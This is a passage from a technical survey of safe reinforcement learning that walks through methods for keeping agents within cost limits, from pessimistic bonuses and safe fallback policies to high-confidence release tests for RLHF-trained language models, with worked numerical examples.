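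Ding and colleagues show that a single policy exists with exactly the average reward and average cost of all the policies. An agent can also get these averages by storing all the policies and picking one at random before each episode. Averaging the parameters of several neural networks would not generally produce these averages, because a network's behaviour isn't linear in its parameters.

The 2021 theorem of Bai and colleagues applies to a single final policy, but only in expectation over the random samples used in training. If nine of ten training runs produce a policy with a cost of 24 and the tenth produces one with a cost of 34, the expected cost is 25. A designer who trains only once could get the policy with a cost of 34.

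OptPess-PrimalDual bounds the running excess at every point in training, so the stretches of over-limit episodes in the third pattern can't keep getting longer. The second pattern could continue forever, because each under-limit episode offsets the over-limit one that follows. Over 1,000 episodes of the second pattern, the running excess would never rise above zero, but the over-limit episodes would exceed the limit by a total of 7,500. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether a low cost in one episode can make up for a high cost in another, as it can with monthly electricity bills but not with collisions.

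### Limits that the agent must estimate

So far, the designer has known d exactly. But the designer of a self-driving car may not know the safety limits in a foreign country, and doctors testing a new drug do not know its maximum safe dose. For such cases, *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) introduces SPOT, an algorithm that estimates the limit from noisy observations while it learns the policy. It averages only the more recent observations, over a window that lengthens during training, so it can follow a changing limit without discarding too much data.

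SPOT then moves the estimated limit by the width of its error range, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. In cost form, the pessimistic version subtracts this width and the optimistic version adds it. Suppose the robot estimates its limit as 25, give or take 4. With an accurate critic, the pessimistic version trains against 21 and earns 6.2, and the optimistic version trains against 29 and earns 7.8. The designer can choose any limit from 21 to 29 by adjusting a setting between 0 and 1. This margin reflects the agent's uncertainty about the limit, whereas CAL's margin reflects its uncertainty about cost.

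Even with pessimistic limits, SPOT's proven bound on total violation grows as √T over T episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the total is ten times as high, while the bound on the average per episode is a tenth as high. The total bound probably still grows because SPOT uses optimistic estimates of the constrained quantities, so its margin covers errors in estimating the limit but not errors in estimating the cost.

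Zuo and He conclude from their bounds that pessimistic limits reduce violations but sacrifice more reward. The greater loss of reward is plausible, as the robot's figures illustrate. The evidence for fewer violations is weaker. Both bounds on violation grow at the same rate, and an upper bound only limits how bad the result could be, so comparing them doesn't show which version would violate the limit less in practice.

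### Lower limits in deep agents

In deep reinforcement learning, lower limits have mostly been a practical precaution, without a guarantee. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues introduced Simmer in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022). The method starts training with a strict limit and raises it step by step to d. They had noticed that agents with lower limits had smaller bursts of cost during training, perhaps because these agents quickly learned to avoid the most dangerous actions.

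A fixed schedule can't respond when costs suddenly rise, so Simmer adjusts the limit using the cost measured in each round of training. One version uses a controller that responds to current and past differences between the measured cost and the planned limit. Another uses a simple learning rule to lower, keep or raise the limit. The policy also receives its remaining budget as an input, because the best action can depend on how much cost the agent has already incurred in the episode. Sootla and colleagues reported fewer violations during training, and more stable learning when the limit applied to average cost.

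Simmer's margin protects the agent while it learns, but shrinks to zero by the time the limit reaches d. If a critic still underestimates cost at that point, no margin remains to offset the error. The method also assumes that the agent can solve the task under the strict initial limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that both the basic multiplier update and the PID version of Stooke and colleagues still oscillate and often violate the limit. Their replacement, which uses a control technique for rejecting disturbances, reduced the number of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. Smaller swings also reduce the margin an agent needs. If cost swings between 20 and 30 around a limit of 25, an internal limit of 20 would keep the peaks at 25, provided the swings stay the same size. If the swings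 shrink to one unit either way, a margin of 1 is enough.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the overshooting to the penalty's timing. For a fixed policy, the ideal multiplier is zero while average cost is below the limit and jumps to its maximum once cost exceeds the limit, even with exact cost estimates. A common modification makes this response gradual, but the penalty still starts only after a violation, and later still if the cost estimates are delayed. The paper proposes a multiplier that uses the returns and costs of the policy's current runs and can respond while the policy is still feasible. A fixed margin also makes the penalty start earlier, when estimated cost passes d − κ, but it holds the final policy's estimated cost at that level too.

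## The case for allowing only policies that pass a pessimistic check

A safety margin can bring an agent's average cost under the limit even though some policies it tries during training far exceed the limit. When the costs are collisions or injuries, some researchers therefore want every policy the agent runs to be feasible, even while it is still learning. The agent can't know a new policy's true cost before running it, so it must first estimate that cost pessimistically, and may run the policy only if the estimate is within the limit.

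Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the agent from ever starting, because without data the pessimistic estimates are so high that no policy passes. The usual solution is to give the agent a policy that its designer already knows is safe. The agent follows this policy until it has learned enough to try something else.

### Starting from a known safe policy

OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, works this way. It handles problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. The designer supplies a strictly safe policy and its true expected cost c₀, so the slack φ is d − c₀. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

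1. For each action in each state, it averages the costs and rewards so far and counts which states followed.
2. It adds a bonus of (1 + HS)β to each average cost, where β = √(log(16S²AHK/δ)/N). Here N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step of the episode, K is the planned number of episodes, and δ is the permitted probability of any violation.
3. It adds up these inflated costs for the safe policy. If the total is at or above (d + c₀)/2, the midpoint between the safe policy's true cost and the limit, the agent runs the safe policy.
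4. Otherwise, it considers all policies with an inflated cost of at most d, and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The 1 in the bonus covers the error in the average cost. The HS covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities, since the probability of each of the S next states can be wrong by up to β and the cost that follows can be as high as H. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these error ranges hold at once. Every policy's inflated cost is then at least its true cost, so every policy that passes the check is feasible.

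For the delivery robot, the safe policy is careful driving, which has a cost of 10, and the limit is 25. The robot always drives carefully until the inflated cost of careful driving falls below 17.5, the midpoint between the two. Suppose that inflated cost has fallen to 16, while the inflated cost of fast driving is 70 because the robot has little data on it. The robot may then drive fast in one run out of six, which brings the average inflated cost to 25. This mix has a true average cost of 15 and an average reward of 5. If more data lower the two inflated costs to 12 and 46, the robot can drive fast in 38% of its runs and earn an average reward of 6.3, compared with 7 for the best feasible policy.

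An agent like this could keep using the best policy that already passes the check and never collect the data that would let others pass. OptPess-LP counters this by raising the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions more than their estimated cost, with a difference of 4H(1 + HS)β/φ. The agent therefore tries unfamiliar actions as much as the check allows.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy exceeds the limit in any episode. The total reward lost over K episodes grows roughly as (H³/φ)√(S³AK), so the average loss per episode tends to zero, as it does for OptPess-PrimalDual.

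### How large the bonus is

Consider a small problem with ten steps per episode, 20 states, four actions, 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05. The logarithm in the bonus is then about 27. After 10,000 visits to a given state and action, β is √(27/10,000), or 0.052, and the bonus is

(1 + 10 × 20) × 0.052 ≈ 10.4.

The true cost of a step is at most 1, but after 10,000 observations of the same action, the algorithm's pessimistic estimate of that action's cost is still 10.

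More data do not shrink the bonus enough. The agent can visit a given state and action at a given step at most once per episode, so N can't exceed 100,000, and at that point the bonus is still 3.3. Over ten steps, the bonuses add up to at least 33, although no episode can cost more than 10. The safe policy's inflated cost therefore never falls below the midpoint, and the guarantee holds only because the agent runs the safe policy in all 100,000 episodes.

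If the cost limit were 5 and the safe policy's cost were 3, the bonuses would have to total less than 1 before the agent could try another policy. Reducing them that far would take about 140 million episodes, even if the safe policy always passed through the same states. The guarantee on reward is also uninformative. With the same slack of 2 and 100,000 episodes, the bound on lost reward, (H³/φ)√(S³AK), is about 28 million before constants and logarithms, but an agent that earned nothing would lose at most one million.

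A designer therefore can't use the theorem's bonus directly. The proof shows that safe learning is possible and how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but its bonus has to cover the worst combination of errors in every state at once. To get a usable bonus of 0.1 after 10,000 visits, the designer would have to replace the factor of 201 with about 2, and the proof would no longer apply. CAL's usual setting of k = 0.5 is a similar practical choice.

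Later theory has improved the growth rates more than the actual numbers. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares OptPess-LP with two successors, DOPE and the paper's own DOPE+. DOPE's loss of reward grows in proportion to S instead of S^1.5, and DOPE+ also reduces the dependence on episode length from H³ to H^2.5. But in the example above, DOPE's bonus, with a correction from Yu and colleagues, is about the same as before, at 12.2 after 10,000 visits and 3.0 after 100,000.

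DOPE+ does far worse at this size. Its formula replaces a factor of 2H with 8√H, which is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps. It also adds a term containing 10,000H²S², which alone makes the bonus about 18 million after 10,000 visits. The term shrinks quickly with more visits, so it doesn't affect the long-run rate, but an agent that used the formula as printed would follow the safe policy for a very long time.

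### Problems with too many states to count

OptPess-LP keeps separate counts for every state and solves a linear programme that grows with the number of states. A robot with a camera has far too many states for this. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to problems where a list of n known features describes each state and action, and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The agent can then apply what it learns about one state to others with similar features, and the bonus is small wherever it has often seen similar features. The paper requires a minimum total utility, which becomes a cost limit if the cost of a step is 1 minus its utility.

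Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, avoids the linear programme by considering only one family of policies. Each policy in the family chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

exp[(optimistic reward − λ × pessimistic cost)/κ′],

where κ′ is a small constant that controls how random the choice is. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the algorithm first tries the largest permitted λ. If even that policy fails the pessimistic check, the agent runs the known safe policy. If the policy with λ = 0 passes, the agent runs that one. Otherwise, the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of λ to find a value close to the smallest that passes. So λ is not a running total of past violations, as it is in SAC-Lag, but a setting that the algorithm chooses afresh for each episode.

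Kitamura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy is feasible. Their algorithm's computing time doesn't depend on the number of states, whereas an earlier method for linear problems needed time that grew as K^H, for K episodes of H steps, and still violated the limit. The agent runs the safe policy in at most n³H⁴/φ² episodes, times a constant and a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of features and φ is the slack. For five features, ten steps and a slack of 2, this expression is already about 310,000 without those factors. The algorithm had no violations in their simulations, but it handles only one constraint and assumes that all episodes start in the same state.

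An alternative is to limit the cost of each step, which other researchers had already done for linear problems. Kitamura and colleagues object that this can be too strict. For example, a drone can briefly use a lot of energy as long as its battery doesn't run out.

### Handing control back to a safe policy

The agent can also run its check during the episode, before each action. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* takes this approach in an algorithm called SOOPER. The agent starts with a prior policy, which is safe but earns little and might come from a simulator or from old data. At step t, the agent's new policy proposes an action a, and the agent takes it only if

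cost so far + γᵗ Q⁺(s, a) < d.

Here Q⁺(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. If the proposed action fails this test, the agent follows the prior policy instead.

Suppose the limit is 25 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. A robot has incurred a cost of 12, and the pessimistic estimate of its proposed action's future cost is 9. The total is 21, so the robot may go ahead. Later, the incurred cost is 18 and the pessimistic estimate is 8. The total is 26, which exceeds the limit, so the prior policy takes over.

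Under this scheme, the prior policy must be able to finish the episode within the remaining budget after each action, but the new policy itself doesn't have to be safe. The agent therefore needs a good cost estimate only for the prior policy, which doesn't change. It can also take more risk in the second half of an episode if the first half happens to incur little cost. A single unlucky episode can still exceed the limit.

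SOOPER trains the new policy in a learned model of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the check would hand control to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from there. The agent thus learns, without a multiplier λ, to avoid a takeover when it can safely collect more reward itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting parts of the environment that the model doesn't yet predict well. As the model improves, Q⁺ falls and takeovers become less frequent.

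The researchers tested SOOPER with five random seeds on each of five simulated tasks where the environment behaved differently from the one used to train the prior policy. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and it matched or outperformed every other method that also did so. They then trained a small remote-controlled race car to drive round three tyres to a goal. Its reward was roughly double the prior policy's, and its measured cost stayed within the limit in all five repetitions.

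These results are more encouraging than the bonus calculation for OptPess-LP, but they don't confirm the theorem's settings. The theorem multiplies the model's uncertainty by at least

γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ,

where n is now the number of variables that describe the state, β is the width of the model's error range in standard deviations, and σ is the size of the random noise. For γ = 0.99 and nine variables, this is 396β/σ. The theorem also requires the model's error ranges to contain the true behaviour. In the experiments, these ranges came from the disagreement among several neural networks, which may all be wrong in the same way.

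### A filter that discourages actions

Kwon and colleagues use a filter, called a shield, that also checks each action against the remaining budget but has no safe policy to fall back on. If the highest prediction from its four critics exceeds the budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x). Suppose the remaining budget is 5 and three equally likely actions have highest predictions of 4, 6 and 8. Their weights become 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so the agent still has a 29% chance of choosing an action whose highest prediction exceeds the budget.

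Kwon and colleagues chose this soft rule because strict filtering is sensitive to errors in the critics. If every candidate fails a strict filter, the agent has to take the one with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low only by mistake. The soft and strict versions performed about equally well in most of the tasks tested.

The soft rule comes with a weaker guarantee. Kwon and colleagues prove that the room left in the budget after an action is at least the room the critics predicted, minus one term for the critics' inconsistency between steps and another for errors in predicting the next state. If these two terms total 0.02 per step, an agent that always chose the action with the most room could still lose 10 units of room over 500 steps. The soft rule also lets the agent choose actions with no room, so Kwon and colleagues state that their result doesn't certify the safety of the whole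 episode.

In tests on 100 new tasks per environment, the shielded agent mostly stayed within its budget on average, except when the budget was close to zero. But in two navigation environments, where the agent had to learn from experience where the obstacles were, it at first incurred more cost than the same agent without the shield, and became safer only in the third episode in one environment and the second in the other. So the shield protected the agent least in the earliest episodes, which a check on every policy is supposed to cover.

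### Testing a language model before release

Language models make it easier to check a policy before it does any harm, because developers can collect and score its answers without showing them to users. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so each episode has only one step and errors can't build up from step to step as they do in a cost critic.

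In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and a cost model learns to give more harmful answers a higher cost. The language model is then trained to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below 0. Training applies this limit through a Lagrange multiplier, the usual method, which does not guarantee that the finished model meets it.

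Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, first sets aside some of the prompts. It trains the language model on the rest under a pessimistic constraint,

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ d.

The trained model then answers the m prompts that it has not seen, and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF releases the model only if

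average cost + t × standard deviation/√m ≤ d,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the permitted probability of releasing an unsafe model. If the model fails, HC-RLHF returns no model, and the developer might keep using the old one.

This standard deviation measures how much costs vary across answers, as WCSAC's measures how much they vary across episodes. But the test divides it by √m, so the added amount reflects only the uncertainty in the average cost and shrinks as the number of test prompts, m, grows. With a standard deviation of 5, δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, the model passes if its average cost is at least 0.1 below the limit.

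The training constraint is much stricter. It sets K to 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the number of answers in each training batch and t takes a separate value for each sample size. For batches of 64, this requires an average cost about 3.4 below the limit, much like a safety margin (κ) of 3.4. Chittepu and colleagues want this extra caution because training compares many versions of the model on the same data, and some look safe only by luck. This form of the selection effect doesn't arise in the test, because the model has not trained on the test prompts.

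If the average cost of the test answers is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples, the probability that a run releases a model that exceeds the limit is at most δ. The share of released models that exceed the limit can be higher than δ. If δ is 0.1 and only one run in five releases a model, up to half of the released models could exceed the limit.

### Results with three small models

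Chittepu and colleagues tried the method on three open language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. With the smallest, they ran 30 trials at δ = 0.1, each with 1,000 training examples resampled from the same data. The method never released an unsafe model in these trials. If the trials were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the promised limit of 10%. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe one.

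In tests on LLaMA3.2-3B with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. Each model was trained only once, but the result is consistent with the purpose of the stricter training constraint.

They also asked GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF's answer was more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It was more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain in helpfulness is surprising, since a stricter limit can't raise the best reward a model could earn. The gain probably reflects differences in how well each training run went.

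### What the held-out test can't detect

HC-RLHF uses the same cost model to train the language model and to test it. Suppose the cost model gives a certain kind of harmful answer a cost of −5 when its true cost is 10. Training may then push the language model towards such answers, because the cost model rates them as harmless. If they make up a fifth of its answers, the average cost in the test is 3 units too low. Increasing the number of test prompts from 4,000 to four million would reduce the uncertainty in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.003, but the average would still be 3 units too low. Of these results, only the comparison by GPT-4 doesn't depend on the cost model.

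The limit is also poorly defined. The cost model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so its scores would fit the data equally well if 5 were subtracted from all of them. A language model with an average cost of 3 would fail the test before the subtraction but pass after it, with an average of −2. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so a cost of 0 has no clear meaning.

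Even with a perfect cost model, the test checks only the average cost over prompts like those in the data. A language model whose answers have a cost of 20 on one prompt in twenty and −5 on the rest has an average cost of −3.75 and passes easily. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if users' prompts change after release, for example because people reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

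Developers could avoid relying on the cost model by having people review the test answers directly. If the reviewers judged correctly and found no harmful answers among 3,000, the true rate of harmful answers on similar prompts would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But developers would have to repeat the review for every new version of the language model.

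## The case for correcting cost estimates only where errors are dangerous

A pessimistic estimate can make a safe action look dangerous, and the agent may then never learn how good the action is. Some researchers therefore raise cost estimates mainly where a low estimate would do harm, such as near known hazards, and keep them close to the ordinary prediction elsewhere. Their methods still limit average cost and allow some violations during training.

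### How pessimism can weaken the learning signal

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative critics make it hard to distinguish dangerous actions from merely unfamiliar ones. A policy improves by following the critic's gradient, which measures how the estimated cost changes as the action changes. If the critic predicts a high cost for almost every action, the gradient is weak and gives little information about which actions are safer. Bethell and colleagues expect this to do the most damage when λ is high, because cost then dominates the policy update. They add that inflated costs compete with reward and slow improvement where the agent is already safe.

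Raising every cost estimate by the same amount preserves the differences between actions. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a true cost of 2 and a familiar, dangerous one has a true cost of 10. If the critic adds 5 to both, they still differ by 8, and the increase affects the policy only through λ, as a safety margin does. But if the critic adds 6 to the unfamiliar action and nothing to the familiar one, the difference shrinks to 2. At λ = 0.2, the penalty on the dangerous action is then only 0.4 larger than the penalty on the unfamiliar one, instead of 1.6 larger. If the dangerous action earns one extra unit of reward, the agent switches to it, so pessimism about the unfamiliar action raises the true cost, at least until λ increases.

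Pessimism can also stall learning. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, built a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present, and the long route always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which is under the limit of 5. But in this test WCSAC had to keep the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes under the limit, which ruled out the short route. It should have learned the long route, but did so in only six of ten training runs, and in three of ten when the guard appeared in 10% of episodes. McCarthy and colleagues found that it could get stuck and take neither route, and they infer that it overestimated the cost of the long route. The strict criterion can't be the reason, because the long route's fixed cost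 of 4 meets the limit in every episode.

### Concentrating caution on uncertain and costly cases

Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), the method of Bethell and colleagues, varies the amount of caution from one training sample to the next. It uses a single cost critic and measures uncertainty with an influence score. For a state s and action a, let g list how strongly each of the critic's weights affects the estimate Q_c(s, a). The score is

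u(s, a) = gᵀ(Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + εI)⁻¹g,

where the sum covers the samples in the current training batch, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high if the estimate depends on weights that few samples in the batch help to determine.

Imagine a driving critic with just two weights, one for motorways and one for mountain roads. If a batch contains nine motorway samples and one mountain sample, the score is 1/9 for motorways and 1 for the mountain road. USC turns the score into a weight,

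w = log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

A motorway sample gets a weight of 0.11 if its predicted cost is low and 0.21 if it is high. The mountain sample gets 0.69 or 1.39. The critic therefore applies about 13 times as much pessimism to a high-cost mountain sample as to a low-cost motorway one.

The contrast may be smaller in a real network. No sample in the batch can score above 1, and a network with far more weights than samples could give nearly all of them a score close to 1. USC's critics have two layers of 256 units, so they have far more weights than the 64 samples in each batch.

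The weight multiplies an extra term in the critic's loss,

log Σ exp(z(s, a′)) − z(s, a),

where z is the estimated cost in standard deviations from the batch average, a is the recorded action and the sum covers randomly chosen alternatives a′. Bethell and colleagues intend this term to raise the estimates for the alternatives, as in Conservative Safety Critics. But the printed formula has the opposite sign from the one that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used. Minimising it would lower the estimates for the alternatives and raise the estimate for the recorded action. The sign may be a misprint.

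Bharadhwaj and colleagues sampled alternative actions from the current policy, whereas USC samples them uniformly from all actions. Sampling from a policy that avoids danger rarely produces dangerous actions, so uniform sampling should find more of them. Bethell and colleagues give a proof that uniform sampling makes the extra term larger. However, the proof involves subtracting the logarithm of the number of alternatives, which is 4.2 for 64 alternatives, so it applies only if the highest-cost actions are more than four standard deviations above the lowest-cost ones.

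Caution alone would leave cost estimates for unfamiliar regions permanently too high, so USC adds a refinement step. After each update, it picks the most uncertain samples in the batch and finds the recorded samples most like them. The critic's new target is the average cost of these neighbours, with more weight on closer ones. If one neighbour at a distance of 1 has a cost of 2 and another at a distance of 3 has a cost of 10, the target is 4. A penalty keeps each change small. The step assumes that cost varies smoothly, which is doubtful at the edge of a hazard. An unfamiliar state just inside the hazard could get a low target from neighbours just outside it.

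USC updates λ from the measured cost of each episode, so an error in the critic doesn't reach λ directly. But the critic does affect the choice of action. If an action's predicted cost is above 0.3, the agent generates alternatives by adding random noise and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, which brings back the selection effect.

### What the 40% and 83% figures compare

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks with five training runs each. All the critics in the table extend DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that does not account for cost on its own. Each cell shows the average reward and cost per episode during training.

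| Task and limit | DDPG | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2, 5 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2, 5 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach, 5 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
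| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The headline figure of about 40% fewer violations refers to average cost on CarButton1, where USC's cost was 37% below that of DDPG, an agent with no cost limit. USC's cost there was still above the limit, and slightly higher than with either of the other two critics. Across the six tasks, USC met the limit only on CarGoal1 and FetchReach.

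The comparison with the conservative critic is a better test of the objection to general pessimism. On the two button tasks, USC earned 16% and 19% more reward than the conservative critic at about the same cost. On FetchReach, where a robot arm moves to a target, it earned much more reward at a lower cost. On HalfCheetah, its cost was more than 90% lower and its reward was 9% lower. The goal tasks provide little evidence either way, because even DDPG was close to the cost limit. The refinement step seems to reduce cost. Without it, USC's cost on CarButton2 was 8.02 instead of 6.32, at about the same reward.

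The 83% figure comes from CarGoal2 alone. Bethell and colleagues mapped the true cost around the hazards and compared its gradients with those of each critic's estimates. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for USC, so USC's error was 83% below the ordinary critic's and 95% below the conservative one's. This supports the claim that general pessimism distorts gradients. However, the conservative critic had the smallest error on a measure of how well each critic separated hazardous from safe areas, at 0.04 against 0.08 for USC.

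In ten test runs after training, the USC agent reached its goal every time on all four navigation tasks and on FetchReach. The conservative critic's agent succeeded in 70% of runs on CarButton1 and 80% on CarButton2. The ordinary critic's agent succeeded in 50% and 0%, and incurred no cost on either task. Its failures look like stalled learning, but the ordinary critic had no added pessimism, so pessimism can't be the only cause of stalling.

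USC's average test costs on CarGoal2, CarButton1 and CarButton2 were 20.3, 15.9 and 13.6. These are far above the limit of 5, but they may be on a different scale from the training costs. Each contact added 0.2 to the cost in training, whereas the test averages are all consistent with 1 per contact. On the training scale, they would be 4.1, 3.2 and 2.7, all within the limit. USC takes up to twice as long to train as the other methods.

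### An extra cost near remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues use the agent's experience of danger, instead of the critic's uncertainty, to decide where to raise the estimate. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), works as follows:

1. It stores the states in which the previous round's policy incurred a cost, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between them.
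2. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in this memory.
3. It computes an extra cost, c_I = √(Σ ξ/(l² + ξ)), where l is the distance to each of the ten states and ξ = 0.001.
4. It adds β times this extra cost to the real cost in the critic's training target, which becomes c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′).

If all ten stored states are identical to the current one, the extra cost is √10, or about 3.2, before MICE rescales it. It falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from all ten, and to 0.1 at a distance of 1. The increase is therefore confined to states near known dangers, although the critic then passes it back to the states that lead there.

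The memory doesn't cover dangers the agent has never encountered. For tasks such as driving, where gathering unsafe examples is too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets. Another limitation is that the extra cost depends only on the state, so braking and accelerating near the same obstacle incur the same extra cost at that step. The critic's estimates for the two actions can differ only because of what happens afterward.

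MICE adjusts the factor β to keep the increase from growing too large. With b for the critic's estimate minus the true value, α for the critic's step size and n for the number of updates so far, the rule is

β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − αb/c_I)).

Suppose β is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the extra cost is 1. If we ignore γⁿ, an estimate that is 2 too low raises β to 0.7, and one that is 2 too high lowers it to 0.3.

The true value is unknown, so MICE instead uses the discounted cost that the current policy incurred in its sampled episodes. The correction therefore needs recent episodes from the current policy. Most episodes stored by an off-policy agent come from older policies, whose costs would be the wrong reference. The reference is also noisy if it averages only a few episodes.

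The factor γⁿ makes the extra cost fade whether or not the critic has become accurate. At γ = 0.99, γⁿ is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500, and the reductions compound because each update starts from the already reduced β. Gao and colleagues need this fading to prove that the estimate converges to the true value. But if the critic still underestimates the cost after several hundred updates, the rule adds almost no correction.

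They also prove a bound on the cost of each new policy when MICE limits how far the policy can move in one update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d − I + √(2δ) γA/(1 − γ)².

Here I is the total discounted extra cost the new policy would incur. The last term allows for the change in policy, with δ and A as in the guarantee for Conservative Safety Critics, except that A now measures cost instead of risk. Without I, this is the bound for CPO, so the extra cost acts as a safety margin whose size depends on how close the policy comes to remembered dangers. With γ = 0.99 and the setting δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400A, and guaranteeing feasibility would require I to be at least that large. The proof also assumes exact costs for the old policy, so it doesn't model the underestimation that MICE is meant to correct.

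### Results for MICE by task

Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and to the PID Lagrangian method, and trained each version for ten million steps with six random seeds and a limit of 25. The other baselines were CUP, Simmer and Sauté RL. Sauté RL gives the policy its remaining budget as an input and is designed to prevent all violations.

| Tasks | Result with MICE |
|---|---|
| Goal (point and car) | Fewer violations than the baselines and higher reward |
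| Circle (point and car) | Fewer violations, with similar or higher reward |
| Button (point and car) | Fewer violations than CPO, with similar reward |
| Four running tasks under a speed limit | No violations during training, and more reward than Simmer and Sauté RL |

Some baselines earned more reward than MICE by exceeding the cost limit, including CPO on the car's goal task and the PID method on HalfCheetah. On the point robot's goal task, MICE also stayed within limits of 15 and 0. Gao and colleagues present most of these results as learning curves without totals, so it is hard to say how large the gains are.

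One test replaced MICE's memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in every state. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A larger constant should have made the agent safer, so the constants may have disrupted training, or chance differences between runs may have contributed. Either way, MICE outperformed all three constants, which favours raising costs near known dangers over raising them everywhere. Using more than ten neighbours made the policy safer but slowed the computation.

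### Optimistic exploration under a cost limit

A more accurate critic needs data about actions whose costs it overestimates, and a cautious policy avoids exactly those actions. McCarthy and colleagues address this with Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC). It trains the policy and λ as WCSAC does, on the average cost of the worst episodes, but explores with optimistic estimates. Before each step, it lowers the estimated cost and raises the estimated reward in proportion to the critics' disagreement. It then shifts the policy's action a limited distance towards higher values of

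optimistic reward − λ̄ × optimistic cost, where λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − optimistic cost)).

This weight on cost has the same form as CAL's rectified multiplier, with c = 1. It falls when the optimistic cost is below the limit, so the agent pursues reward where it expects to be safe.

In the maze, ORAC learned the long route in 18 of 20 training runs, compared with 9 of 20 for WCSAC. Its gains elsewhere were smaller. McCarthy and colleagues tested both on two navigation tasks with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes. On the goal task, both met the limit, and ORAC's reward was 34.2 compared with WCSAC's 33.8. On the button task, they earned about the same reward, but the average cost of the worst half was 9.6 for ORAC and 11.9 for WCSAC. In a task of heating a building through random power cuts, both met the limit, and ORAC lost 8% less reward than WCSAC. SAC-Lag lost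 less than half as much reward but exceeded the limit.

McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't limit the cost incurred during exploration. COX-Q, by Li and colleagues, adds such a limit. If the predicted cost of the policy's action is at or below d, the agent explores in the direction of higher predicted reward. If the predicted cost is above d, the agent combines the reward and cost gradients, then removes any part of the combined direction that would lower reward or raise cost.

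Suppose a car can change its speed and steering. One unit of extra speed adds one unit of reward and one unit of cost, and one unit of right steering adds one unit of cost. With λ = 0.2, the combined direction is 0.8 units of extra speed and 0.2 units of left steering, which would raise cost by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. COX-Q changes the direction to 0.5 units of extra speed and 0.5 units of left steering, which still raises reward but leaves cost unchanged.

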